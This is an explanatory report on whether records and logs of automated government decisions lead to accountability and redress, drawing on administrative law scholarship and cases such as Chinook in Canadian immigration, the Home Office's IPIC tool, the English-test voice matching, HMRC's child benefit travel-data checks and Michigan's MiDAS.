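# Do logs of automated government decisions improve accountability in practice?

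## What a decision log is and how it could lead to a remedy

In an automated administrative decision, software makes a public body's decision about a person, or shapes it by scoring, flagging or drafting. Governments use this software to calculate benefit payments, select tax returns for inspection and sort visa applications. Some systems apply fixed rules that officials wrote. Others use machine learning models, which apply statistical patterns found in past cases. Nearly all of these systems keep records, and lawmakers and researchers hope that when a decision is wrong, someone can use the records to find the mistake and correct it.

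It is unclear whether decision logs lead to remedies in practice. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false welfare debts, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a risk-scoring algorithm treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Both harmed many people before anyone corrected the problems at scale.

Redress means reversing a wrong decision, repaying money or paying compensation. Individual correction provides redress to one person who challenged a decision, while collective correction provides it to everyone affected by the same fault, whether or not they complained. When software is involved, individual correction can reach far fewer people than collective correction would, because a faulty rule produces the same mistake in every case it is applied to.

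### Logs, case files, reasons and registers

A log is a time-stamped record that a system makes of its own inputs, steps and outputs. For a benefit decision, the entries might show that at 02:14 the system fetched an income figure from the tax office, applied version 3.1 of a calculation rule and wrote a debt of $1,200 to the person's account. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025) uses the term "audit trail". The guide is non-binding advice from the office that handles complaints about Australian federal agencies. It recommends that an audit trail start with the legal authority for the decision, link each key decision point to the relevant legislation, and identify who made the final decision and who changed anything along the way.

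A case file is everything a public body holds about one person's case, including letters, notes and log entries. If a claimant phones to dispute the income figure, the caseworker's note of the call belongs in the file, even if the calculation system logged nothing. The administrative record plays a similar role in American courts. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), agencies must document the information they considered, the alternatives they evaluated and their reasons, and courts review that documentation for rationality and legality.

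Reasons are the facts and rules that a body gives to justify a decision, and they may differ from what the log shows. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says users should not be able to alter the audit trail, but sees a practical case for letting officials edit a statement of reasons so that the recipient can understand it. The letter can leave out a long calculation if the audit trail shows every element and the person can get it on request. A bare printout of the outcome is not enough. This advice is sensible, but editing can also make the letter inconsistent with the log. For example, an official could write "your income was too high" when the decision was based on a mismatched date of birth.

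A public register of algorithms differs from a decision log because its entries describe systems, not decisions about particular people. The British register collects information about how and why public bodies use algorithmic tools, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* counted 125 records in it by April 2026. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 409 entries and found that about a quarter did not specify what data the system used, and that entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret its output. The paper calls the result "visibility without contestability". A decision is contestable when the affected person can realistically challenge it and the challenge can change the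 result.

Registers can lack detail even about the systems they describe. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) quotes one municipal entry that read "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes", meaning that the municipality had assessed the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. The entry did not state who took part or what they found, so it gives an ombudsman or a litigant very little information to use.

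### Why a record alone is not accountability

The usual definition of accountability in this field comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum that is entitled to an account, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

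Account-giving has three stages: information, questioning and judgement. A log provides raw material for the first. It contains no justification, and if nobody has the standing to ask about it, the process stops there. Bovens similarly argues that transparency is a precondition of accountability but need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. He also holds that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely handing over information. However, he interprets "consequences" loosely enough to include ombudsmen, many of whom cannot punish anyone but can be very effective in securing redress.

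An agency may also have a duty that the affected person cannot enforce. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty enforced through an agency's chain of command from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to send the notice, its superiors can object, but the resident cannot use the framework to compel the agency to send it.

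Governments can also provide accountability without redress, or the reverse. A minister may resign over a faulty system while its victims wait for their money, or an agency may quietly refund people without explaining its actions. Both are partial successes, so anyone assessing logs has to specify whether they are measuring accountability or redress.

Most organisations do not design their logs for an outside forum. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, in sectors such as commerce and finance. Most (87%) reported automatic recording. The most common purpose was to monitor or improve the system's performance (74%), followed by checking that it ran correctly and finding bugs (65%). Only 11% had ever received an outside query or challenge about their records. The survey did not sample government agencies,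 so its percentages cannot be applied to them directly, but a log designed for debugging is likely to lack information that a tribunal would want.

### Reviewability

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English administrative law, the body of rules that governs how public bodies make decisions. A court on judicial review mainly examines how the body reached its decision rather than whether the outcome was right. The decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, must not rely on information that is factually wrong, must not hand the decision over entirely to someone else, and must avoid even the appearance of bias.

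A reviewer can check much of this without understanding the inside of a model. To test whether irrelevant matters played a part, the reviewer looks at which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on, what data went in for this person, and which output the official relied on. Each of those checks needs a record, and the framework works backwards from the checks to the records. It divides the life of a system into four stages:

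- commissioning: defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement
- model building: collecting data, preparing it, training, testing
- decision-making: deployment, use, consequences
- investigation: audit, disclosure

At every step, the people responsible work out who is likely to have to account to whom, then choose records that are relevant to that relationship, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate to the transparency required, and comprehensible to whoever will receive them. Recording everything is neither proportionate nor comprehensible, because it overwhelms reviewers and creates its own privacy risk. Once the system is in use, Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from manuals and specifications.

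A log covers only one part of this wide framework, the running of the system, so it can miss faults that arise elsewhere. If a calculation rule has no basis in law, the software will still execute it correctly and every log entry will be in order. The evidence of the fault will be in the commissioning papers, which may include legal advice or show that nobody asked for it.

The framework is a method for deciding what to keep. The paper does not prescribe record formats or report a trial in a working agency, and it acknowledges that transparency achieves little without separate control mechanisms.

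### From record to remedy

A log leads to a full remedy only if the system captures the event, the entry is accurate, someone can obtain the record, that person understands and uses it, a reviewer has the power to act on it, and the correction reaches everyone affected.

Logs often lack information that a reviewer later needs because designers and users never thought to record it. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity".

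No procedure that reads only a decision record can tell a true record from a false one of the same form, so somebody has to compare the record with outside evidence. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) tested automatic checks on 164 variants of three synthetic decision records, each variant with one deliberate defect. Validation against the record format rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. More elaborate checks caught further defects, but a false record in the right form passed them all. Brandes wrote both the records and the checks, so the numbers don't measure how the checks would perform on real files, though the same limit applies there. People also tamper with records. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of the 100 respondents had seen staff resist or evade record-keeping, and one described mass changes to data to meet performance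 targets, which colleagues reversed after the audit.

People can only ask for a record if they know it exists. American federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI systems since December 2020. Gaikwad and colleagues recount that a 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people and let them opt out, and that its replacement in April 2025 dropped both duties but kept the inventories and the provisions on appeal and human oversight. Agencies can also refuse requests. In one of the 43 disputes that Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Idaho claimed that the formula behind its Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret.

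Someone who obtains a record may still not learn why the decision was made. Brandes also examined 25 real statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under EU law after restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is tiny, comes from private companies, and was coded by a language model with one human checking. Still, these explanations were missing even though the law requires a "clear and specific" statement and the platforms had a set format to fill in.

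The last two steps depend more on institutions than on records. In Arkansas, an algorithm substantially cut home-care hours for nearly half of the Medicaid recipients it assessed. The state gave back pay and made case-by-case adjustments for people who sued, but resisted auditing or changing the algorithm. It abandoned the system only after further lawsuits and public outcry. The Idaho plaintiffs avoided the trade-secret claim by arguing that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and won a settlement in 2017. Pi and colleagues found that the settlement was still incomplete in 2026. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to plan for this stage before they switch a system on. The options range from suspending decisions and remaking them one by one to waiving debts on a large scale.

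### A worked example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system makes 10,000 wrong decisions. The agency properly records 90% of them and explains half of those intelligibly. Of the people who get an intelligible explanation, 10% bring a challenge, and 60% of the challenges succeed. Multiplying 10,000 by these rates gives 270 corrected decisions.

| Scenario (invented numbers) | Calculation | Decisions corrected |
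|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 270 |
| Perfect recording | 10,000 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 300 |
| Every recorded decision explained | 10,000 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 540 |
| Perfect recording and explanation, and every challenge succeeds | 10,000 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 | 1,000 |
| One successful ruling applied to every recorded case | 10,000 × 0.9 | 9,000 |

Perfect recording adds 30 corrections. Even if everything else worked perfectly, a system that relies on individual challenges could correct at most 1,000 decisions, because only one person in ten complains. Applying a single ruling to all similar cases corrects 9,000.

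The log is also most useful in the last row, where the agency applies a ruling to everyone it can find. Recording one more wrong decision then leads to one more correction. That is about 33 times as many as when people must challenge decisions one at a time, which yields 0.03 of a correction on average (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6).

The model is crude. It rules out a remedy for any unrecorded decision, but a person with old payslips can sometimes win without the state's log. The collective scenario requires a ruling on the shared fault rather than on something peculiar to one case, records good enough to identify the other people affected, and an agency that is willing or ordered to look for them.

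### What kind of evidence exists

Few measurements of these rates exist. The evidence comes mostly from public inquiries, court cases and audits, with a few experiments. An inquiry with the power to demand documents can reconstruct a single failure in great detail. Court cases test claims against an opponent, but only where somebody had the money or allies to sue. Experiments can isolate one factor, such as the wording of an explanation, though participants usually have no real debt at stake. Auditors can sample ordinary decisions, including ones nobody complained about, but only those the agency recorded.

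The cases that reach the public are a skewed selection, because failures that left no records are the least likely to come to light. In another invented example, 100 systems are faulty and half of them are well documented. If journalists and courts expose 40% of the well-documented failures and 10% of the others, the public learns of 20 well-documented failures and 5 others. Good records then appear in 80% of known scandals, although only half of the faulty systems had them.

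Collections of scandals are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out the cases where logging worked best. If staff notice a fault in the log and repair it within days, no inquiry follows and no researcher hears of it. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that public sources favour high-profile incidents. They chose well-documented cases and stopped collecting when new ones added no new patterns. That suits their purpose, but their 43 disputes should not be used to estimate a success rate.

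Case evidence is better at testing the narrower claim that good records are enough to secure redress. One thoroughly documented case in which records existed but redress did not follow refutes it.

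## Immigration systems and what their records leave out

Immigration departments usually keep the outcome of an application and the official's stated reasons, but much less about what the official saw before deciding. This gap matters less when a refusal contradicts the applicant's own documents, because the applicant can often overturn it by pointing to them. But if the fault lies in a risk flag, an AI-written summary or a mislabelled voice recording, a reviewer needs a record of that earlier step.

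### How Chinook works

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) built Chinook to process visitor visa, study permit and work permit applications faster. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes it as a Microsoft Excel tool that the department piloted in 2018 and launched in 2019. It takes application data from the Global Case Management System (GCMS), the department's main case system, and displays it in one place, so officers don't have to load several slow screens. A sample study at overseas offices in December 2020 found efficiency gains of 18–30%. IRCC says Chinook uses no AI, makes no recommendations and is optional for officers.

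The Federal Court (2024) described the tool in more detail in *Mehrara v Canada*. One module sorts an applicant's details into columns, such as age and marital status. Officers make the decision in another module, which offers pre-written refusal reasons that they can adapt to the applicant. Officers can open the original documents while using Chinook, but the final text of a refusal doesn't show whether they did. It also doesn't show whether they wrote a given sentence or picked it from the list.

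Chinook also holds working notes, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note", and risk indicators, which warn officers about trends the department has detected. According to an affidavit by the immigration lawyer Will Tao, some of these indicators come from a separate tool that scans incoming applications for patterns that data mining has linked to past problems, such as misrepresentation. A risk assessment officer receives a summary, decides whether to investigate and passes any results to the officer handling the application.

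IRCC deletes the spreadsheets that Chinook generates at the end of each day. It says this protects privacy, because keeping them would create a second database of personal information. The court found that GCMS holds everything in the spreadsheets except the working notes, so the main loss is those notes.

### *Mehrara* and the deleted notes

Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, ran a production business until the pandemic halted it. She was admitted to a master's course in management at a Canadian university and applied for a study permit, explaining how the course would help her start a new business. An officer who doubted that she would leave Canada afterwards refused the permit, and with it her son's visa. The officer thought that travelling with her child weakened her ties to Iran and that the course was not a logical next step in her career.

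Mehrara and her son asked the Federal Court to find the official record incomplete because it lacked the working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheet. They also asked it to stop presuming, in all Chinook cases, that the officer had considered all the evidence. Applicants who want missing documents normally file a motion for their production, but these applicants had not, because they saw no point in asking for files that the department had already deleted. Justice Michael Battista ruled on the issue anyway, applying the principles he would apply to such a motion.

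Battista rejected both requests. A tribunal has to produce the relevant documents in its possession, and relevance depends on what the applicant alleges. This case was mainly about a mismatch between the evidence and the officer's reasons, which a court can find by comparing the two. Battista held that working notes record passing thoughts that the final reasons replace, and that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine them all. Risk indicators had played no part, because the GCMS entry read "N/A" and the officer testified that she did not know what they were. The spreadsheet only rearranged information available elsewhere.

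The applicants still won because the officer had not explained why Mehrara had less reason to return to Iran when her husband was staying there. The officer also had not explained why she doubted the study plan despite detailed evidence for it. The court sent both applications to a different officer.

Proving that error did not require the deleted notes, but the ruling is less reassuring to someone who suspects a different error. Suppose an officer's working note read "too many from this region already", while the refusal letter discussed only career plans. The letter might seem reasonable, and the note would be the best evidence that the real reason was something else, but the department would probably have deleted it by the time the applicant received the letter. *Mehrara* also relied on the surviving GCMS entry to establish that no risk indicator was involved. The entry is fair evidence,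 especially alongside the officer's testimony, but it would also read "N/A" if someone had seen a warning and the system had failed to record it.

Battista acknowledged part of this problem, saying that a record without Chinook material might be inadequate in other cases, particularly where risk indicators were present. He also warned that systematic daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", but he did not order the department to stop it. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary on the case, concludes that applicants will get few details from a court unless the reasons suggest that a tool affected the decision improperly. It recommends that critics use access-to-information requests and seek changes in the law.

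### Challenges to the tool and challenges to the reasons

Applicants have generally lost when they challenged the use of Chinook itself and done better when they challenged the reasons given for a decision. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews *Mehrara* and four earlier Federal Court cases. In *Haghshenas*, the applicant claimed that AI had made the decision through Chinook, but the evidence showed that an officer had made it. In *Raja*, the applicant argued that the tool's speed made the assessment unfair, but provided no evidence that it had caused the officer to miss anything.

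*Safarian* and *Khosravi* concerned what officers had written. The notes in *Safarian* were largely stock phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Sébastien Grammond held that stock phrases are acceptable if the court can still see that the officer considered the applicant's facts, but he set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly addressed a detailed study plan. Grammond noted the use of Chinook without finding that it had caused the error. Karas and Asadi explain that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application.

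| Case | Main complaint | What the court held |
|---|---|---|
| *Haghshenas* (2023) | AI made the decision | An officer made it |
| *Raja* (2023) | Chinook made the process unfair | No evidence that it caused an omission |
| *Safarian* (2023) | Stock phrases in the reasons | The reasons were illogical |
| *Khosravi* (2023) | The officer overlooked the study plan | The officer considered it inadequately |
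| *Mehrara* (2024) | Missing Chinook records and poor reasons | The records were unnecessary, but the reasons were unreasonable |
| *Juárez Lopez* (2025) | Use of Chinook and poor reasons | Both complaints failed |

In the last case in the table, Ana Karen Juárez Lopez, a Mexican with degrees in special education and international trade, was refused permission to study personal fitness training in Canada. Her GCMS file showed the same time for the officer's reasons and for the note that the officer had used Chinook, which might suggest a rushed decision. The Federal Court (2025) held that matching time stamps do not establish how long the officer spent on the application. It upheld the refusal because her explanation of her plans was vague.

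The court was right about the time stamps. An officer could save both entries at once after studying the file for an hour or for ten seconds. To distinguish the two, the system would have to log when the officer opened the application and which documents they viewed. That log could prove that the officer never opened the study plan, but not that they read the documents they did open.

Without such a log, lawyers have tried to estimate reading time from other sources. In *Mehrara*, the court rejected the applicants' estimate because it rested on untested assumptions. Their lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, has since pointed to internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. That average is a good reason to audit the process, but it doesn't show how long an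 officer spent on any one file. Bulk processing is also hard to prove. In *Kamyab*, a 2026 case about an entrepreneur's work permit, the Federal Court rejected an allegation of "mass refusal", as reported in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026). One applicant's file is unlikely to contain evidence of how an office handled many others.

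These cases illustrate a difficulty that *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) identifies. An applicant has to prove that a tool affected the decision, but often cannot get the information needed to do so.

The problem is worse for automated triage, which sorts visa applications before an officer opens them. The immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media that the records applicants can obtain include no simple note of whether triage played a role, and that applicants have no formal way to challenge the classification. Moayyed said she had seen wording about risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. This could mean indicators are rare or officers seldom write them down. The same article describes a University of Toronto study of Reddit posts in which applicants compared bank balances and waiting times to guess what had happened to their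 files.

### The department's reply

IRCC denies that it destroys the basis for its decisions. In a reply to a parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, an official said that GCMS retains officers' determinations, decision notes, refusal grounds and refusal letters, whether or not the officer used Chinook. The official added that the department does not delete the determinations or the officers' rationale for them.

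This is consistent with *Mehrara*. The department keeps the officer's reasons and deletes the working notes. The disagreement is about whether the reasons are enough. The department had hoped for an earlier ruling on this in *Ocran*, which it chose to test whether court records in Chinook cases were complete, but it acknowledges that the court dismissed the application in February 2022 without deciding the point. In February 2026, Tao, Moayyed and another lawyer launched an organisation to monitor the department's tools (Mach, 2026, *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*).

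Applicants now receive more of the records the department keeps. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), the department has sent officers' decision notes with most temporary residence refusals since July 2025, and with most permanent residence refusals since May 2026. Because it may remove sensitive parts of these notes, IRCC tells people who go to court to state that they have not received the reasons, even if they have a note, so that the court can request the full version. The change saves applicants a separate request, but it does not recover deleted working notes.

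Courts also hold the department to what its officers wrote. In *Bista*, a 2026 case about a Nepalese study permit applicant, the Federal Court refused to let government lawyers replace the visa officer's reasons with their own, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case*. The government can therefore lose a case because an officer recorded too little, which gives officers a reason to write fuller explanations but not to preserve the material behind them.

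### Refusals involving generative AI

In February 2026, IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health researcher with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The refusal letter described her job as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that Adé had never done this work or claimed to have done it. The letter disclosed that the department had used generative AI in reviewing the application. It also stated that an officer had verified the generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the Toronto Star.

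The department's policy allows for this kind of use. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, an official briefing note, bars generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications" but lists creating summaries among the department's uses of generative AI. If an officer relies on a summary that misstates the applicant's job, the error can determine the result even though the officer makes the decision.

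Adé's lawyer asked for reconsideration, and the department reopened the file. Adé could identify the mistake without a log because she knew what her job was. Powell therefore advises applicants to check how a refusal letter describes their duties. This can help them catch an obvious invention, but a summary can also omit strong evidence, and the letter may then contain nothing false for them to notice.

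Her lawyer believed that the AI had invented the job description, and told the Toronto Star, "I would love to see what the officer saw." The wrong duties could also have come from another applicant's file. If so, the department may have disclosed one person's data and misjudged two cases. If the model made them up, every application summarised with the same tool needs checking. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the documents the system gave the model, the text the model returned and any changes the officer made. Reopening one file corrects that one case without requiring anyone to find out what caused the error.

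A false statement in a decision does not prove that AI was involved. In *Horvath*, decided in November 2026, the Federal Court reviewed a tribunal's decision to strip a man of refugee status after learning of a harassment conviction in Hungary. On the central question of whether harassment was a serious crime, the tribunal had quoted a Federal Court ruling that did not exist. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that Justice Angus Grant called the origin of the quotation "completely unclear" and sent the case back. Nobody raised AI in the proceedings. The man's own lawyer blames carelessness, and the tribunal's parent body says it directs members not to use AI in their decisions. The court could correct the decision without knowing where the quotation came from, but anyone checking whether the same source had misled other adjudicators would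 need to know.

### IPIC and one-sided explanations

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Outsiders know about it largely from documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the regulator. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the training materials mention bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers European residents after Brexit. The tool processes data that may include a person's health, vulnerabilities, detention history and location from a GPS tag.

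The Home Office still withholds explicit details of which actions the tool recommends, arguing that migrants could use them to "game" the system by submitting false information. Privacy International replies that knowing what kinds of recommendation exist would not reveal how the tool reaches them. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces freedom of information law, sided with the Home Office on the remaining redactions, accepting that an exemption protecting immigration controls covered them.

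According to Privacy International, the disclosed documents require officials to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. Officials also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. The group argues that these rules push busy staff towards agreeing, because accepting takes less work. This is plausible, but evidence about the design doesn't show how often officials agree without checking.

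The resulting log also would not show whether officials had considered a case before accepting the tool's recommendation. A written reason for a rejection is evidence that an official considered the case, and a manager can compare many such reasons to find recurring faults in the tool. An acceptance records only that someone agreed, whether they spent half an hour on the file or clicked a button without opening it. A high acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody checks them.

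Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and officials reject 20 of the wrong ones and accept everything else. The log will contain 20 rejections with explanations and 980 acceptances without them. Nothing in the log will distinguish the 80 errors that officials missed from the 900 correct recommendations they accepted. Managers who measured the tool's accuracy by counting rejections would report an error rate of 2% instead of 10%.

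Requiring a reason for every acceptance would make accepting a recommendation as much work as rejecting it, but officials could respond with stock phrases. A better test would be to give a random sample of cases to a second official who does not know what the tool recommended. Analysing many records together can also help, as in research on the risk scores that American officers use in immigration detention. But a migrant who receives a log entry that reads "accepted" still cannot tell whether anyone reviewed the recommendation.

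### Voice recordings in the English-test cases

When the Home Office acted against students accused of cheating in English tests, recordings existed, but the students disputed whether the test company had attached them to the right people. In February 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* filmed fraud at British centres offering the Test of English for International Communication, which foreign students used to support visa applications. Stand-ins took the speaking test for paying candidates, and an invigilator read out the answers to another part of the exam.

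Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the test, used voice-recognition software to search its stored recordings for the same voice under different candidates' names, because a professional stand-in would sit the test for many people. Two trained listeners then checked each match. If both confirmed it, ETS classified the test as invalid. It classified other tests as questionable, typically because of wider concerns about the test centre.

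*Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) is a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government departments. ETS had classified 58% of about 58,000 British tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office used these classifications to cancel or refuse students' permission to stay. The auditors found that the Home Office lacked the expertise to validate the results and did not initially seek an expert opinion on them.

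The evidence against an individual student was often a line in a spreadsheet that marked their test as invalid. Students could ask ETS for the recording, but a stranger's voice on it did not clear them, because it could mean either that a stand-in had taken the test, as the Home Office alleged, or that ETS had stored someone else's recording under the student's name. To decide which had happened, a tribunal needs evidence of where the recording came from, when, and how ETS linked it to the candidate.

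The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, came to see this evidence as stronger over time. In *SM and Qadir* (2016), it found numerous weaknesses in the Home Office's general evidence about the ETS process. It considered the evidence just strong enough to require an answer from the students. Both students gave convincing answers and won. In *DK and RK* (2022), which both appellants lost, the tribunal heard further evidence, including on whether ETS could have mixed up its files. It accepted that errors were possible but did not think this undermined the results, and held that the evidence was "amply sufficient" to require a response.

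The later ruling makes sense if mix-ups were rare, because organised cheating was widespread and a stranger's voice on a recording was then much more likely to belong to a stand-in than to result from a mix-up. But an innocent student whose recording ETS did misplace has the difficult task of answering the accusation years after the test with personal testimony, such as how they travelled to the centre or why they had no need to cheat.

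Many students could not give that testimony in person, because the law allowed them to appeal only after leaving the country. In *Ahsan* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that an appeal from abroad was an inadequate remedy for students who needed to give live evidence and had no realistic way to do so. The National Audit Office reported that by March 2019 tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals connected with the tests, and students had won about 3,600. The number of successful appeals does not show how many people were wrongly accused, because some appeals succeeded on human rights grounds and some innocent students may never have appealed. The auditors concluded that it was difficult to estimate how many innocent people the Home Office had treated as cheats.

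## When the record is wrong

A log can accurately record what a system did and still be wrong about the person it concerns. Suppose an airline tells the government that a woman has booked a flight to Spain, and she then cancels. The entry "outbound flight, 3 March" matches what the airline sent, but she never left. An auditor who checks only whether the software followed its rules will miss the error.

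Such errors can enter at several points. Input data may be false or incomplete before it reaches the system, like the booking for a flight that the mother didn't take. In a wrong match, the system joins or compares records that don't belong together, such as one person's travel history and another person's benefit claim, or a three-month wage total and a one-week claim. Each record may be true on its own. A wrong reason code misstates why an official made a decision, whether or not the decision was right. Exposing wrong input data requires evidence of where it came from, when, and what anyone did to it. Exposing a wrong match requires both original records, and exposing a wrong code requires other evidence of the official's reasoning, such as a recorded phone call.

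### Child benefit and border records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may not hear from them between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. In 2021, HMRC began asking the Home Office whether travel records could reveal these cases.

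The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) traces the data from its collection to the letters HMRC sent. Most of it was passenger information that carriers send to the government before a journey, so it includes people who then miss the flight or change their plans. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the data on arrivals was not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. HMRC supplied claimants' names, addresses, birth dates and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office identified those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks, and warned that the data could not establish where anyone lived.

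A 2024 pilot suggested that the data was useful. From a random sample of 200,000 claimants, the Home Office found 4,262 matches. Experienced HMRC staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages, for signs that people were still employed in Britain, and dropped 527 of them. After removing another 79 for other reasons, HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries and judged 61% of the claimants ineligible.

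The experienced staff were not yet available for the full rollout in August 2025. HMRC decided that the PAYE check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office data also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

By October, HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants. They included people who had cancelled trips, and people who had flown out and come back by ferry or train, which the flight data did not cover. Some Northern Ireland residents had flown abroad and returned across the land border with Ireland. In some cases, the child had not been born at the time of the supposed absence. The auditors also found travel records that were incorrect or matched to the wrong person.

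The first letter told claimants that their payments had already stopped. It gave them a month to send return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from their doctor. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) received a 14-page form with 73 questions. Someone who had cancelled a trip would have no return ticket to send. If a claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit.

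HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. Software still shaped the decisions, since the travel match determined whose payments staff would consider stopping.

The warning came from journalists and from claimants, who began phoning in large numbers in October. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* says that articles in The Detail and the *Guardian* exposed the reliance on unused airline bookings. HMRC's performance figures tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented but did not directly measure claimants' experience. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. By mid-November it had run a simpler PAYE check and automatically restored 5,327 payments, which meant it had asked thousands of families to prove something for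 which it already held good evidence.

HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave the results up to 27 July 2026 in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. Of about 23,700 closed cases, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants (61%) as eligible and found 9,300 ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 (90%) were eligible. The Detail had earlier reported more than 17,000 wrongful suspensions, but HMRC corrected its figures in March 2026 after further checks, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

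The 61% could be too high or too low. After the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which may have cleared some who had moved abroad. But it also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible. The number it counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as it reconsidered cases.

The National Audit Office and HMRC's internal auditors blamed weak management more than the data. No single senior official was responsible for the exercise, and working-level staff had dropped the early PAYE check without a formal risk assessment. HMRC could not tell the auditors how many people had received the 14-page form or how long it took on average to restore a payment. *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) reported that Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs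 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, praised the pilot but called the rollout "poorly managed".

This was better redress than most. HMRC changed course within two to four weeks, backdated the payments and corrected thousands of cases without waiting for those families to win a challenge. It could do so because it had a list of everyone whose payments it had suspended and a second database to check them against. But compensation went only to people who could show financial loss or distress. 51 people had received a total of £3,200 by April 2026.

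### How MiDAS turned mismatches into fraud

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. When an employer's record differed from a claimant's, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, one question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits.

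In a 2019 appeal court opinion, reproduced by vLex, the claimants alleged that the questionnaire did not explain why the agency suspected them. They also alleged that certain answers, or no answer within ten days, automatically produced a finding that the person had knowingly misled the agency. A log could accurately record each step of this process: the detected mismatch, the questionnaire, the missing reply and the finding of fraud. The finding still wouldn't follow from the earlier steps, because a missing reply is not evidence of what someone intended.

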